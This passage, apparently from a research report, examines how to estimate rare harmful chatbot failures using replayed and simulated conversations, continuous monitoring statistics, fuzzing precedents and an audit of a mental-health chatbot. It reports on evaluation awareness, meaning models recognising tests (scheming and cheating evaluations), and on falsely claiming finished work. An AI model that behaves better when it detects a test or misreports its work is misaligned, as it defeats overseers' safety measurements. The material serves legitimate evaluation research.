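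Because a replay regenerates one reply per conversation, it can easily miss a failure that occurs at only one point. Suppose a typical conversation has ten replies, and in three of every million conversations the chatbot encourages a suicidal user in one reply. The failure rate is then 0.3 per million replies. A million replays would have a 26% chance of including such a reply, compared with 95% for a million complete conversations.

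Williams and colleagues suggest stratified sampling to find rarer failures. But a developer can only replay situations that users have already been in. If a new feature, such as better memory, leads people to use the chatbot in new ways, old conversations won't include those uses.

### A version for outsiders

Researchers outside OpenAI can't see its users' conversations, but they can replay WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. WildChat's users got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish their chats.

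Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with three GPT-5 models. The estimated rates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Replaying WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would do better in a given category 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and found a wider spread of errors. For 95% of the predictions, the error was at most a factor of 11 in either direction. Six kinds of misbehaviour linked to longer tasks with tools, such as falsely claiming to have finished work, had errors about 37 times larger than the others.

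WildChat is a poor source of crisis conversations. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting. People who agreed to publish their chats probably also held back their most private problems. An outside tester could still use WildChat to find out how a chatbot treats ordinary users, which is expensive to measure with simulated users.

Sheahan and Carroll also found some indirect evidence that conversations with invented users predict how models behave with real ones. They replayed 10,000 real users' prompts from WildChat with 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. Eleven of those models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated red-teaming tool, which uses entirely artificial conversations. The two methods ranked the 11 models almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.97).

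This suggests that invented conversations can show which models behave better overall. It is weak evidence about rare failures because, as Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge, common faults could determine both rankings. A simulation could also rank two chatbots correctly while overstating both failure rates tenfold.

### Does the chatbot know it is in a test?

A model may behave better when it detects a test than it does with real users. A simulation that triggers this detection, called *evaluation awareness*, could underestimate the real failure rate no matter how many conversations it runs.

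Williams and colleagues measured it in three ways, using conversations in which GPT-5.2 was the chatbot. They asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 whether each conversation came from a test or from real use. They searched the chatbot's written reasoning for statements that someone was testing its *alignment*, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. They also searched that reasoning for any thoughts about how the chatbot's work would be checked.

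| Source of the conversation | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning considers how its work is checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replay of real conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming (secretly pursuing other goals) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 62% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76% |
| SWE-Bench, a set of programming tasks | 100% | 0% | 29% |

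In each of the conventional tests, between 98.9% and 100% of conversations were classified as tests. By this measure, the replay looked just like real use. Some real conversations were mistaken for tests, mostly when people were trying out the chatbot or asking for help with schoolwork.

#### Why this doesn't carry over to invented users

The replay probably looked real because nearly all of its text was real. A language model writes every message from an invented user, and the target may detect the test if the messages are too tidy, the story is too dramatic, or each reply leads too neatly towards the dangerous topic. OpenAI's comparison of the methods lists artificial data as a possible source of such clues.

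The figure of nearly 100% doesn't carry over to simulated users either. The conventional tests were exam questions, programming tasks and staged scenarios, none of which involved a simulated person in distress. The detector often relied on obvious signs, such as a request for a file called "solution.py". The recognition rate for a well-written simulated user could be anywhere between 5% and 100%.

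*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* found no case in which a chatbot recognised the SIM-VAIL audit. But a chatbot can recognise a test without mentioning it. In the tests for cheating, GPT-5.2 identified every conversation as a test when asked, yet its reasoning mentioned an alignment test in only 1.2% of them.

An operator could test whether the target recognizes simulated conversations by mixing them with real ones and asking a copy of the target to pick them out. OpenAI used a similar check to improve a simulation of its own staff's programming work, in which a language model imitated the computer systems that the AI agent was using. At first, a detector shown one real and one simulated continuation mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. After the simulator got access to the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time,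 records of past system responses and read-only network services, that share rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Nobody has reported running this check on simulated users in a mental health crisis.

### Invented users compared with real people

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with real people on the same task. The researchers gave 1,298 adults in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them to name possible conditions and choose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants got help from one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever sources they normally would, mostly web searches. The researchers then repeated the chatbot part with GPT-4o playing the patient, running each of the ten scenarios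 ten times with each chatbot.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated users with a chatbot | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real people with a chatbot | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

Testing with only the simulated users would have made the chatbots look much more helpful than they were. Real participants with a chatbot did no better than the control group without one, and were worse at naming conditions.

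The simulated users also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, the level of care was either right all ten times or wrong all ten times. Repeating a conversation therefore added almost no information. This is an extreme case of the correlation, described earlier, between runs of the same profile.

The simulated users also did not show which scenarios were hard for real people. When simulated users scored ten percentage points higher on a scenario, real people scored only two or three points higher on level of care, and the slope was clearly above zero for only one of the three chatbots. A weak slope is partly to be expected because nearly all the simulated scores were 0% or 100%. But for naming conditions, there was no relationship between simulated and real scores.

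A possible reason is that real people left out important information. This happened in the first message of 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, and in 9 of those the person never supplied it. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause. Two people described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and the chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. The simulated patient had the whole scenario in its instructions and a short prompt telling it to use plain language.

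This experiment is limited evidence about simulation. The researchers collected the human data in 2024, with models that have since been replaced, and used one simple patient prompt. They measured whether people reached the right decision, not whether the chatbot said something dangerous. The participants were healthy people acting out a written case, so they may differ from real patients. Still, a chatbot's reply depends on what the user tells it, so a simulated user who explains too well can also miss dangerous replies that real users would get.

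### What realism ratings show

More recent simulators are based on real conversations. Matos, Buege and colleagues (2026), in *The complexities of patient-centred conversational artificial intelligence*, analysed 2,053 real conversations between patients and a chatbot and found that people differed widely in how they communicated and expressed emotion. They built a simulator that separately sets the medical facts and the patient's emotional state, conversational strategy and writing style. Fifteen people tried to tell its conversations from real ones and were right 55% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

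That is good evidence that each conversation looks plausible. It doesn't show that the simulator produces each kind of patient as often as that kind occurs in reality, or that a chatbot fails as often with simulated patients as with real ones. A simulator could pass the same test by producing thousands of slightly different versions of one convincing patient.

Judgements of realism can also be misleading. To evaluate *MATRIX*, a framework for testing medical chatbots, Lim, He and colleagues (2025) showed 13 members of the public four pairs of transcripts. One transcript in each pair came from a real consultation, and the other from an AI system talking to a simulated patient. Most participants thought the artificial one was more realistic in three of the four pairs. Some said real patients give short, direct answers, while others said real patients are imprecise.

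*Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?* (Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and Huang, 2026) also found that people identified GPT-4o patients' answers less accurately than chance. If readers find artificial patients more convincing than real ones, a higher realism score doesn't necessarily mean a simulation is closer to reality.

Some studies don't compare their simulations with real patients. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) compares its virtual patients with actors who play patients for medical training, because privacy rules make real conversations hard to get. Actors learn a case and present it clearly, so they may share some of a language model's faults.

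Clinicians' ratings have the same weakness. The 27 doctors who rated SIM-VAIL's conversations scored their realism at 4.15 out of 5 on average. Belli and colleagues reported that clinicians found the first simulated users in VERA-MH highly realistic, but the team later had to correct the unnatural writing style of early versions.

### Too articulate and too much alike

A simulated user who writes clearly can make a chatbot look safer than it is. Shawon, Irbaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI*, tested a system that helps choose antidepressants. They built patient profiles from US health records and varied how well the patients could talk about their health. One patient might name a drug and its dose, while another might say "my morning pill for my nerves".

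Across 500 simulated conversations, the system correctly identified the medical facts 81.9% of the time for the most health-literate patients and 47.6% for the least. Its recommendations were also worse for the least health-literate patients. The patients were simulated, so the size of the gap among real people is uncertain, but a test that used only health-literate patients would have missed the problem. Matos and colleagues also found that the way their simulated patients communicated could significantly change how urgently chatbots advised them to seek care.

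Simulated patients may also reveal too much. *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026) describes the simulator as part of the measuring instrument, because its answers determine what evidence an interviewer gets and how hard it is to obtain. One remedy it discusses is giving the simulated patient only some of the facts at a time. When testing how a chatbot handles suicide risk, an operator could hold back the person's plan until the chatbot asks about it, so a chatbot that never asks would never learn of it.

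#### The average patient

Even if each simulated user is believable, the group may be too uniform. *The Average Patient* (2026) tested this with questionnaires, including the PHQ-9, on which people rate how often they have had each of nine symptoms of depression, from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"). Two people can have the same total score of 15 with quite different symptoms. One may barely sleep or eat, while the other sleeps well but feels worthless and thinks about death.

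The researchers had 17 language models answer questionnaires as patients and compared them with real people who had the same total score. Across all the questionnaires, the simulated patients varied 1.5 to 11 times less than the real people. At PHQ-9 scores from 15 to 24, the simulated patients reported all of the first eight symptoms in at least 99% of cases, compared with about half of real people. Models told to play a mildly depressed person typically scored 12, which is in the moderate range.

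People who pretend to be ill don't necessarily exaggerate in this way. In a separate study of post-traumatic symptoms, students told to fake an injury for money answered "not at all" nearly as often as injured students with the same total score. The models gave that answer at most about a third as often.

The explanation uses *entropy*, a measure of variety in bits. Simulated patients can differ only because their instructions differ or because the model answers partly at random, so

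variety of answers ≤ variety of instructions + randomness of the individual answers.

Instructions that name one of four severities add at most two bits of information, enough to distinguish four patients. Four hundred different descriptions could add up to 8.6 bits. But if the model treats most of them as "a depressed person" and gives the usual answers, much of that variety won't appear in the conversation. Adding random noise doesn't solve this, because real symptoms tend to occur together in certain patterns, which noise weakens.

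Larger models, more detailed personas and better prompts helped, but none removed the difference. The best remedy was to give the model a real person's answers to the questionnaire and have it put them into words. In interviews, this restored half to two-thirds of the missing variety.

Uniform patients can also make a system look worse than it is. In the same study, an AI interviewer judged how severe each patient's depression was. It agreed with the stated severity for only a quarter of the patients built from a severity label, compared with about half of those built from real symptom profiles. Patients in the first group had nearly every symptom regardless of their label, so part of the interviewer's low score came from the simulator's mistake.

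For rare failures, a lack of variety among simulated users matters more than a shift in their average behavior. Suppose a chatbot misses the danger only when a suicidal user is cheerful, sleeps well and is making plans for next week. A simulator that gives every suicidal user insomnia, despair and no appetite may never create such a user, even in a million conversations.

### Testing the model or testing the product

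SIM-VAIL, VERA-MH and Bean's team all tested models through a *programming interface*, the route software developers use. This route can leave out the public product's memory, crisis pop-ups, system prompt and the filters that block some replies.

A simulation could overstate or understate a product's failure rate. Suppose a model encourages self-harm in ten of every million conversations, and the product's filter blocks nine of those replies. A test through the programming interface, which bypasses the filter, would overstate the product's failure rate tenfold. But if the product stores a user's delusion from last week and treats it as fact, a test that starts with an empty memory would understate the rate.

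Such differences can cause errors even in the developer's own forecasts. OpenAI's calculator-hacking error came mainly from a mismatch between the replay and the live service, although the company had access to both. In the comparison of WildChat with real use, OpenAI's models ran with all the safety measures that its users get. But Sheahan and Carroll compared models from four companies through the programming interfaces, so the accuracy they had measured for OpenAI's products doesn't necessarily apply to their ranking of those models.

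The product can also change while the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical category of misbehaviour varied more from week to week within a release than from one release to the next. Updates to the system prompt and changes in what users were asking for may together explain this.

An operator can run its simulated users through the customer's route, with the real system prompt, filters and memory switched on. For memory to have an effect, some of the simulated users need a history, such as several weeks of earlier chats on the same account. An outside tester who can run only a few hundred conversations that way could run the same profiles through both routes and compare the failure rates. For very rare failures, both counts would probably be zero, so the comparison would have to use a more common failure, such as not asking a suicidal user about immediate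 danger.

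## What does running the simulation all the time add?

While a chatbot stays the same, each day of continuous simulation adds to the evidence about it. When something changes, continuous simulation can reveal a new fault within days, instead of the months it could take with occasional tests. But if there are far fewer simulated conversations than real ones, the simulation will usually find a fault only after many real users have encountered it, unless the operator fills the simulated conversations with dangerous situations.

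### Evidence that builds up between updates

Suppose an operator runs 5,000 simulated conversations a day, each with a different simulated user, and finds no failures. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the failure rate is 600 per million after one day, 100 per million after six days and 20 per million after a month. A single test of 150,000 conversations would also give a limit of 20 per million, so the gain comes from the number of conversations, not from spreading them out.

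After an update, the old results describe a version no longer in use, and pooling them with the new ones can hide a fault. Suppose the chatbot passes 300,000 simulated conversations over 60 days, and an update then raises its failure rate from almost nothing to one in 10,000. There is a 61% chance that all of the next day's 5,000 conversations pass. If they do, an operator who pooled all 305,000 would report an upper limit of about 10 failures per million, a tenth of the true rate. The 5,000 new conversations alone give a limit of 600 per million, which is correctly above the true rate of 100 per million.

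Starting again after every small edit probably wastes evidence, since many updates leave most behaviour unchanged. The operator could give old conversations less weight, but can't tell from the old data how much less. If the developer changes the chatbot every week, this stream also never collects more than 35,000 conversations on one version, so the upper limit on the failure rate never falls below 86 per million.

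### How soon a new fault appears

If the operator runs n simulations a day, the fault occurs in a share p of them, and the judge has sensitivity s, the average number of days until the judge flags the fault is

1 / (n × p × s).

If a fault occurs in one of every 10,000 conversations and the judge catches 90% of failures, running 5,000 simulations a day detects the fault in 2.2 days on average. It detects 95% of such faults within about 6.7 days. Each quarterly test of 1,000 conversations has only an 8.6% chance of catching the same fault.

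That comparison combines the effects of timing and size, since the stream is also 455 times larger than the quarterly test. In the last column of the table, the quarterly test has the same number of conversations as the stream.

| | Daily stream | Small quarterly test | Large quarterly test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations per quarter | 455,000 | 1,000 | 455,000 |
| Chance that one quarter's conversations catch the fault | Almost 100% | 8.6% | Almost 100% |
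| Average time from fault to first flag | 2.2 days | Nearly 3 years | About 45 days |

Most of the improvement over the small test comes from making the test larger. Running the conversations daily then cuts the average delay from 45 days to about two.

These times run only to the first correct flag, which a reviewer still has to recognise as correct. A judge with a specificity of 99.2% would raise about 40 false flags a day from 5,000 conversations. Reviewing those takes nearly seven hours a day at ten minutes per transcript, and the judge flags a real failure about once every two days. If the reviewers fall a week behind, the fault stays in the deployed chatbot for another week.

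### How many real failures come first

If the service handles a million real conversations a day and the fault is as common there as in the simulation, 100 real conversations a day contain a failure. Over 2.2 days, that makes about 220 before the first flag. The failure rate cancels out of this calculation, because a more common fault harms people faster but also appears in the simulation sooner. The expected number of real failures before detection is simply

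real conversations per day / (simulated conversations per day × sensitivity).

An unenriched stream much smaller than real traffic will therefore usually detect a fault only after the fault has harmed users, however rare or common it is. This operator would need over 1.1 million simulated conversations a day, more than the service's real traffic, to expect fewer than one real failure before detection.

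If enrichment makes the fault a hundred times as common in the simulation as in real use, the average time to the first flag falls to about half an hour and the expected number of real failures to about two. Even then, the simulation has only a 31% chance of finding the fault before any real user does. The gain disappears if the update causes failures in ordinary-looking conversations, which the enriched stream leaves out.

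Running the simulation before the update goes live is better, because no real user can encounter the fault yet. About 33,000 ordinary conversations, or 330 enriched ones, would give a 95% chance of catching it. Once a developer does this before every release, the daily stream is mainly useful for catching faults that the release test missed or that begin between releases.

### Faults that begin without a model update

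Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults of this second kind. On 5 August 2025, a routing error began sending about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which distributes requests among servers, made the error much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. Two other bugs appeared in late August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The other could make the same prompt work on one request and fail on the next.

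Anthropic first deployed a fix for the routing error on 4 September, 30 days after the error began. Even at the start, 1,000 requests to the affected service would have included about eight misrouted ones, so rarity wasn't the obstacle. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Running more simulated conversations would have helped only if the judge grading them could recognise the damage.

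The rate of the same error also varied by cloud service, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's but staying below 0.0004% on Google's. A simulation that used only Google's service would probably have missed it. Routing was also "sticky", so if a user's first request went to the wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too. Simulated users who shared one session could therefore all get the faulty server or all avoid it.

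Anthropic promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. In April 2026 it published a second account, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, about three changes to its coding tool. One change was meant to clear the model's earlier reasoning a single time when a user returned after more than an hour away. A bug made it do this on every later turn as well, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive. A simulated user who always answers within seconds would never have triggered this bug, so some simulated users need to leave and come back hours later.

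Another change, an instruction to write shorter answers, passed several weeks of internal testing, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one measure. Anthropic's evaluations did not at first reproduce any of the three problems, and the April account does not report anything that continuous evaluation caught. These faults all concerned general quality, so they are only indirect evidence about dangerous replies.

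### Checking the results every day

For failures that already occur at a low rate, the operator has to decide whether a few extra cases mean the rate has risen. Checking every day makes false alarms more likely, as does testing for many harms at once. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 20 independent checks have a 64% chance of at least one. Daily checks on accumulating data overlap, so this chance grows more slowly, but it keeps growing as long as the checks continue.

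In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) measured how often repeated testing raises false alarms, using scores that language-model judges gave to chatbot answers and summaries. A standard test, repeated after every new observation, raised a false alarm on 75% of unchanged streams in one dataset and 67% in the other.

A *sequential test* lets the operator look at the results at any time. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) uses a form called testing by betting, in which the tester places imaginary bets against the claim that nothing has changed. If the claim is true, no betting strategy can be expected to make money, and by Ville's inequality the chance of ever turning a stake of 1 into 20 is at most one in 20.

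Suppose the old rate of a rare failure is one in 10,000 and the operator wants to know if it has doubled.

1. Start with a wealth of 1.
2. After each conversation without a confirmed failure, multiply the wealth by 0.9998/0.9999, which reduces it by about 0.01%.
3. After each confirmed failure, multiply it by 0.0002/0.0001, which doubles it.
4. Raise the alarm if the wealth reaches 20. This keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm at or below 5%.

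Each multiplier is the probability of the result at the doubled rate divided by its probability at the old rate. At the old rate, the operator would expect three failures in the first 30,000 conversations. Eight failures would bring the wealth to about 13, and nine would bring it to about 25 and raise the alarm.

If the rate has doubled from the start, the alarm comes after about 84,000 conversations on average, or 17 days at 5,000 a day. A fixed test needed about 91,000 conversations to have an 80% chance of detecting the same rise. The sequential test responds faster to larger changes. If the rate has risen tenfold, the alarm comes after about 5,500 conversations on average, or just over a day.

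#### When the change comes late

This version works badly when the chatbot has behaved normally for a long time. After 60 days at the old rate, the wealth would typically have shrunk to about 0.0001. If the rate then doubled, it would take about 240,000 conversations just to get back to 1.

The usual remedy is the *cumulative sum* method, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. The operator resets wealth to 1 whenever it falls below 1. The alarm then comes about 59,000 conversations, or 12 days, after a doubling. However, the 5% guarantee no longer holds. With the threshold still at 20, a chatbot that never changed would set off a false alarm about every 680,000 conversations, or four and a half months. A higher threshold would make false alarms rarer but detection slower. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) presents monitoring deployed models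 as this same trade-off between false alarms and delay.

Richter and colleagues tested their method on small open models whose safety training they had deliberately removed. It usually detected the change in toxicity within hundreds of prompts, and it raised false alarms less than 5% of the time. It won't detect rare failures as quickly. Every answer in their test had a toxicity score and so provided some evidence, but when only one conversation in 10,000 fails, most of the evidence comes from a handful of conversations.

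#### When the assumptions fail

These guarantees hold only if their assumptions are true. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) applied related methods to real streams of forecasts, and one type of detector raised an alarm in all 135 runs at every threshold tried. Reusing the same profiles to test a chatbot could have a similar effect, because one dangerous profile can double the wealth several times in a row. The operator can check for this by running the whole system on a frozen copy of the chatbot, where any alarm about a change in the chatbot is false.

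Changing the mix of simulated users can also mislead. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) notes that betting tests remain valid under any sampling scheme, so a tester may choose new cases based on earlier results. However, the claim under test must still hold for the cases chosen. If the operator reacts to a failure by simulating more suicidal users, the failure rate in the stream will rise even though the chatbot hasn't changed.

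#### Has the chatbot changed, or the judge?

An update to the judge can make failures appear to rise. Li's solution is a fixed set of 200 items that people labelled before monitoring began. The judge scores one of them again after every five ordinary items, and a second betting test tracks the gap between its scores and the human labels. The chatbot has no influence on these items, so if the gap changes, the judge has changed.

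Li replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash partway through the stream. The second test detected the switch in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on the other. When Li used only 50 items and scored them a quarter as often, the test detected the switch in 7% of runs.

The new judge's average scores had shifted by up to seven percentage points. Measuring rare failures requires far more precision. A fall in specificity from 99.2% to 99.1% would add an average of 0.2 false positives per 200 harmless transcripts, so a set of that size would almost never reveal it.

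### Kinds of failure nobody has seen yet

The stream may also turn up failures of a new kind. The *Good–Turing estimate* gives the chance that the next conversation will contain one:

number of kinds seen exactly once / number of conversations.

The chance that the next conversation will show a new kind of failure is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of conversations so far. To see why, imagine removing one conversation at random from those collected. It shows a kind of failure found in none of the others only if it is the sole example of that kind. The next conversation has nearly the same chance of showing a kind not found in the others. If 150,000 conversations contain 12 kinds of failure and three of those kinds occurred once, the estimate is 3/150,000, or 20 per million. At 5,000 conversations a day, the operator should expect a new kind about every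 ten days.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied the estimate to *fuzzing*, which means running a program on many automatically generated inputs to try to make it crash. After 12 hours of fuzzing a library that reads images, the tool had tried 63.6 million inputs without a crash. It had taken 447 paths through the code exactly once, so the chance that the next input would take a new path was about seven per million. Another 12 hours brought this down to 0.8 per million. An undiscovered crash would count as a new path, so these figures are also upper limits on the chance that the next input would reveal one.

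Böhme counted paths because counting crashes would have given an estimate of zero. Counting failures also gives zero for a chatbot that has shown none, so the operator should use the rule of three instead. Chatbots have no obvious equivalent of a path. An operator could group replies by meaning, but the estimate would depend on how narrow the groups were, as it does when failures are grouped by kind.

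The estimate can also be wrong in either direction:

- It is too low when the tester steers towards what has already produced results. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that a tester who relies on it in such cases may need to continue for orders of magnitude longer than expected.
- It is too high when several new things appear together. In an invented example from Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, one run enters unexplored code and raises the estimate to 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. They count the runs that contain something seen only once, which gives 0.03. By the same rule, a conversation with four new kinds of failure would count once.

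Even a correct estimate applies only to the next simulated conversation, not to the next real one.

### The record of continuous fuzzing

Software fuzzing is also the closest precedent for a test that never stops. OSS-Fuzz, a free Google service, continuously fuzzes widely used open-source programs. By May 2025 it had helped find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs in 1,000 projects, according to Google's *OSS-Fuzz* page.

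There is good evidence that running the simulation all the time catches many new faults early. Google (2017) reported that it often found them within hours of the change that caused them. *Raise or Check?* (2026) cites two studies. In one, the service found most regressions (faults introduced by a change) within a week. In the other, 77% of the bugs it found were recent.

Yet *What Happens When We Fuzz?* (2023), which analysed 44,102 reported issues, found that bugs had existed for a median of 324 days before they were detected. Developers then fixed them in a median of two days. Detection probably took so long because fuzzing is quick only where a test already reaches the code, and other bugs go undetected until someone writes a test that reaches them.

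Continuous testing can miss bugs for years. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes how a researcher found 29 new vulnerabilities in GStreamer, a media program that OSS-Fuzz had tested for seven years. The tests reached only about 19% of its code. GitHub also warns that developers may feel protected once they enroll a project and then forget about it, even when the fuzzing has stopped working. A chatbot operator could make the same mistake with a simulation that has raised no alarms for months.

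Fuzzing has a large advantage over chatbot simulation because a crash is usually easy to recognise and repeat. Ding and Le Goues, in *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs*, classified 13% of 23,907 bugs as "flaky", meaning that the same input didn't reliably reproduce them. Developers had left 86% of the flaky bugs unfixed, compared with 12% of the others. OSS-Fuzz usually ignores a bug it can't reproduce unless the bug appears very often. Under the same rule, chatbot testers would usually ignore the rare, severe failures they are looking for, because a harmful reply that appears once in thousands of attempts can't be reliably reproduced.

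### Operating the stream

Published accounts describe parts of continuous simulation. Anthropic has promised continuous evaluation, and Williams and colleagues at OpenAI simulated deployment before a release. A pilot at Singapore's Changi Airport briefly came close to the full method. None of these accounts reports detection times or false alarms for a continuous stream.

The Changi pilot tested AskMax, a chatbot that answers travellers' questions. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* reports that the pilot was part of a programme that began in February 2025 and paired specialist testing firms with organisations that use AI. AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025) reports that one of the firms, Guardrails AI, generated about 100 multi-turn conversations per topic and ran them on a copy of the chatbot. Three automated judges checked for invented facts,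 toxic language and needless refusals. The firm adjusted the judges over three or four rounds until they matched the airport's criteria, and people reviewed a sample of the verdicts. The plan was to test the chatbot, improve it, and test it again.

One hundred conversations per topic can reveal common errors, but they have only about a 1% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations. The copy of the airport's chatbot included the airport's current information, which made the test more realistic. But a copy on separate servers can't reveal a fault in the live servers, such as Anthropic's routing error, so a continuous simulation needs to send at least some of its conversations through the public service.

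#### Fixed and fresh conversations

A stream has to measure trends and discover new failures, which require different conversations. If the operator runs 5,000 conversations a day, 2,000 might use a fixed set of profiles, each run once a day with the same user model and judge. A change in their failure rate then probably comes from the chatbot. The other 3,000 could use new profiles, some drawn at random for the Good–Turing estimate and some aimed at situations that look dangerous. If the operator has to replace the user model, running the old and new ones side by side for a while shows how much of any change in the failure rate comes from the replacement.

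A model update should trigger a larger run before release, as should changes to system prompts, filters, memory and servers, because Anthropic's faults came from changes of this sort. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations for every change to its coding tool's system prompt. For changes that might make the model less capable, it also adds a waiting period and a gradual release.

#### Keeping simulated and real users apart

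Simulated users need their own accounts. Otherwise their conversations could end up in training data or inflate the operator's estimate of how many people are in distress. If the product can alert a counsellor or a crisis line, the operator should replace that connection with a stand-in that only records the attempt, so an invented emergency never takes up a real responder's time. Any label marking the traffic as artificial should be invisible to the target, which might otherwise behave differently.

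Profiles based on real conversations risk exposing private details to the test system. Williams and colleagues automatically removed identifying information from ChatGPT conversations before using them, and published only aggregate results. Removing names may not hide the identity of someone with an unusual life story, so combining details from several people would be safer.

#### Cost

Li's stronger judge cost about 0.16 cents per call, for roughly 600 tokens of input. If a 20-turn transcript is ten times as long and the price rises in proportion, judging 5,000 transcripts a day would cost about $80. Generating the transcripts would cost more, about $1,600 a day on the same assumptions, because both models must reprocess the whole conversation at every turn. Reusing stored computations can reduce this cost.

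Staff time may be the tighter limit. In the Changi pilot, a second firm, PRISM Eval, sent AskMax about 27,000 adversarial prompts. That part of the pilot took about 50 hours each from the airport and the firm, and a week of work by the chatbot's developer. PRISM Eval also upgraded its platform during the pilot, which broke the existing test scripts. Staff running a stream for years would regularly have to fix problems like this, as well as review flags every day.

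#### Who acts on an alarm

A confirmed severe failure should go straight to a named person who can, at any hour, change the system prompt, tighten a filter or restore an earlier version. A statistical alarm is less urgent and more often wrong, so the first step is to check whether the judge or the simulated users have changed. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* gives a reason not to automate the response, since the damage in its forecasts came from reacting automatically to alarms.

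The next step is to find the cause. When user complaints about Claude rose sharply on 29 August, Anthropic didn't immediately connect the rise with that day's load-balancing change. A dated log of every change, including those to servers, would make such connections easier. OSS-Fuzz also automatically reruns a failing input on earlier versions to find when the fault began. With a chatbot, each version needs many runs. If a profile leads to a failure in one of every 100 conversations, it takes about 300 clean runs to be reasonably sure that an earlier version didn't have the fault, and another 300 to be reasonably sure that a repair has removed it.

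## How does simulation compare with reviewing real conversations and incident reports?

Reviewing real conversations is the most direct way to measure how often a chatbot fails its users, but every failure it uncovers has already reached someone. Incident reports sometimes describe what happened to the user afterwards, but they can't give a failure rate, because most failures go unreported and nobody knows how many conversations could have led to one. Simulation can find a failure before any user does, but testers need the other two sources to learn which situations to simulate and how common they are.

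### What the Ash audit found

Slingshot AI built the chatbot Ash for mental health support. *Beyond Simulations* describes an audit of 20,000 real conversations with Ash. Four of the paper's six authors are Slingshot AI employees. Ash has two safeguards for users who mention suicide or self-harm. The conversational model should suggest a crisis line or similar help, and a separate classifier checks the user's messages and displays a banner with crisis resources if it detects a risk. The audit counted a failure only when a user at risk received neither.

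The researchers drew the conversations at random from users who had agreed to share their data for research. A language-model judge checked each conversation four times for suicidal thoughts or self-injury. When the judge flagged a conversation that the classifier had not, two psychologists reviewed it, and a third settled any disagreement.

| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10,000 | 10,000 |
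| Readings (out of four) that had to raise a flag | 1 | 3 |
| Conversations the judge flagged | 576 | 224 |
| Of these, already detected by the classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Sent to the psychologists | 276 | 68 |
| Psychologists confirmed a risk | 45 | 35 |
| User received no crisis resources | 3 | 0 |

The threshold changed between the two months because the September rule produced more false alarms than the psychologists could keep reviewing.

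All three failures involved self-injury without suicidal intent, and none was clear-cut. One user wrote the ambiguous abbreviation "SH" at the end of a conversation. Another promised Ash that they would contact someone, but received no hotline number until two conversations later. The third said that talking to Ash had made the urge to self-harm go away. Ash offered no crisis resources in that conversation, but the user had received them a week earlier and received them again three days later. A judge that sees one conversation at a time can't take into account the conversations before and after it.

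### Three figures, three denominators

The audit produced three figures for how often Ash failed, and the largest is more than 30 times the smallest.

| Figure | What it means | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 20,000 (0.015%) | Failures found among all sampled conversations | Omits any failure the judge missed |
| 3 of 800 (0.38%) | Failures found among flagged conversations | Doesn't apply to ordinary traffic |
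| 3/600 (0.5%) | Upper limit from a random sample with no failures | Very imprecise |

Clinicians read 600 conversations drawn at random from the 20,000, without knowing what the judge or the classifier had decided. They found no failures, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/600. The 3 comes from that rule and is unrelated to the three failures.

The 0.5% upper limit is the most cautious figure because it doesn't depend on the judge. The clinicians could have found a failure that both the judge and the classifier missed. But 600 conversations are too few to set a tight limit on rare failures, since 0.5% still allows for 100 failures in the 20,000 conversations. To lower the limit to 0.015%, clinicians would have to read 20,000 conversations and find no failures, which would take over 3,300 hours at ten minutes each.

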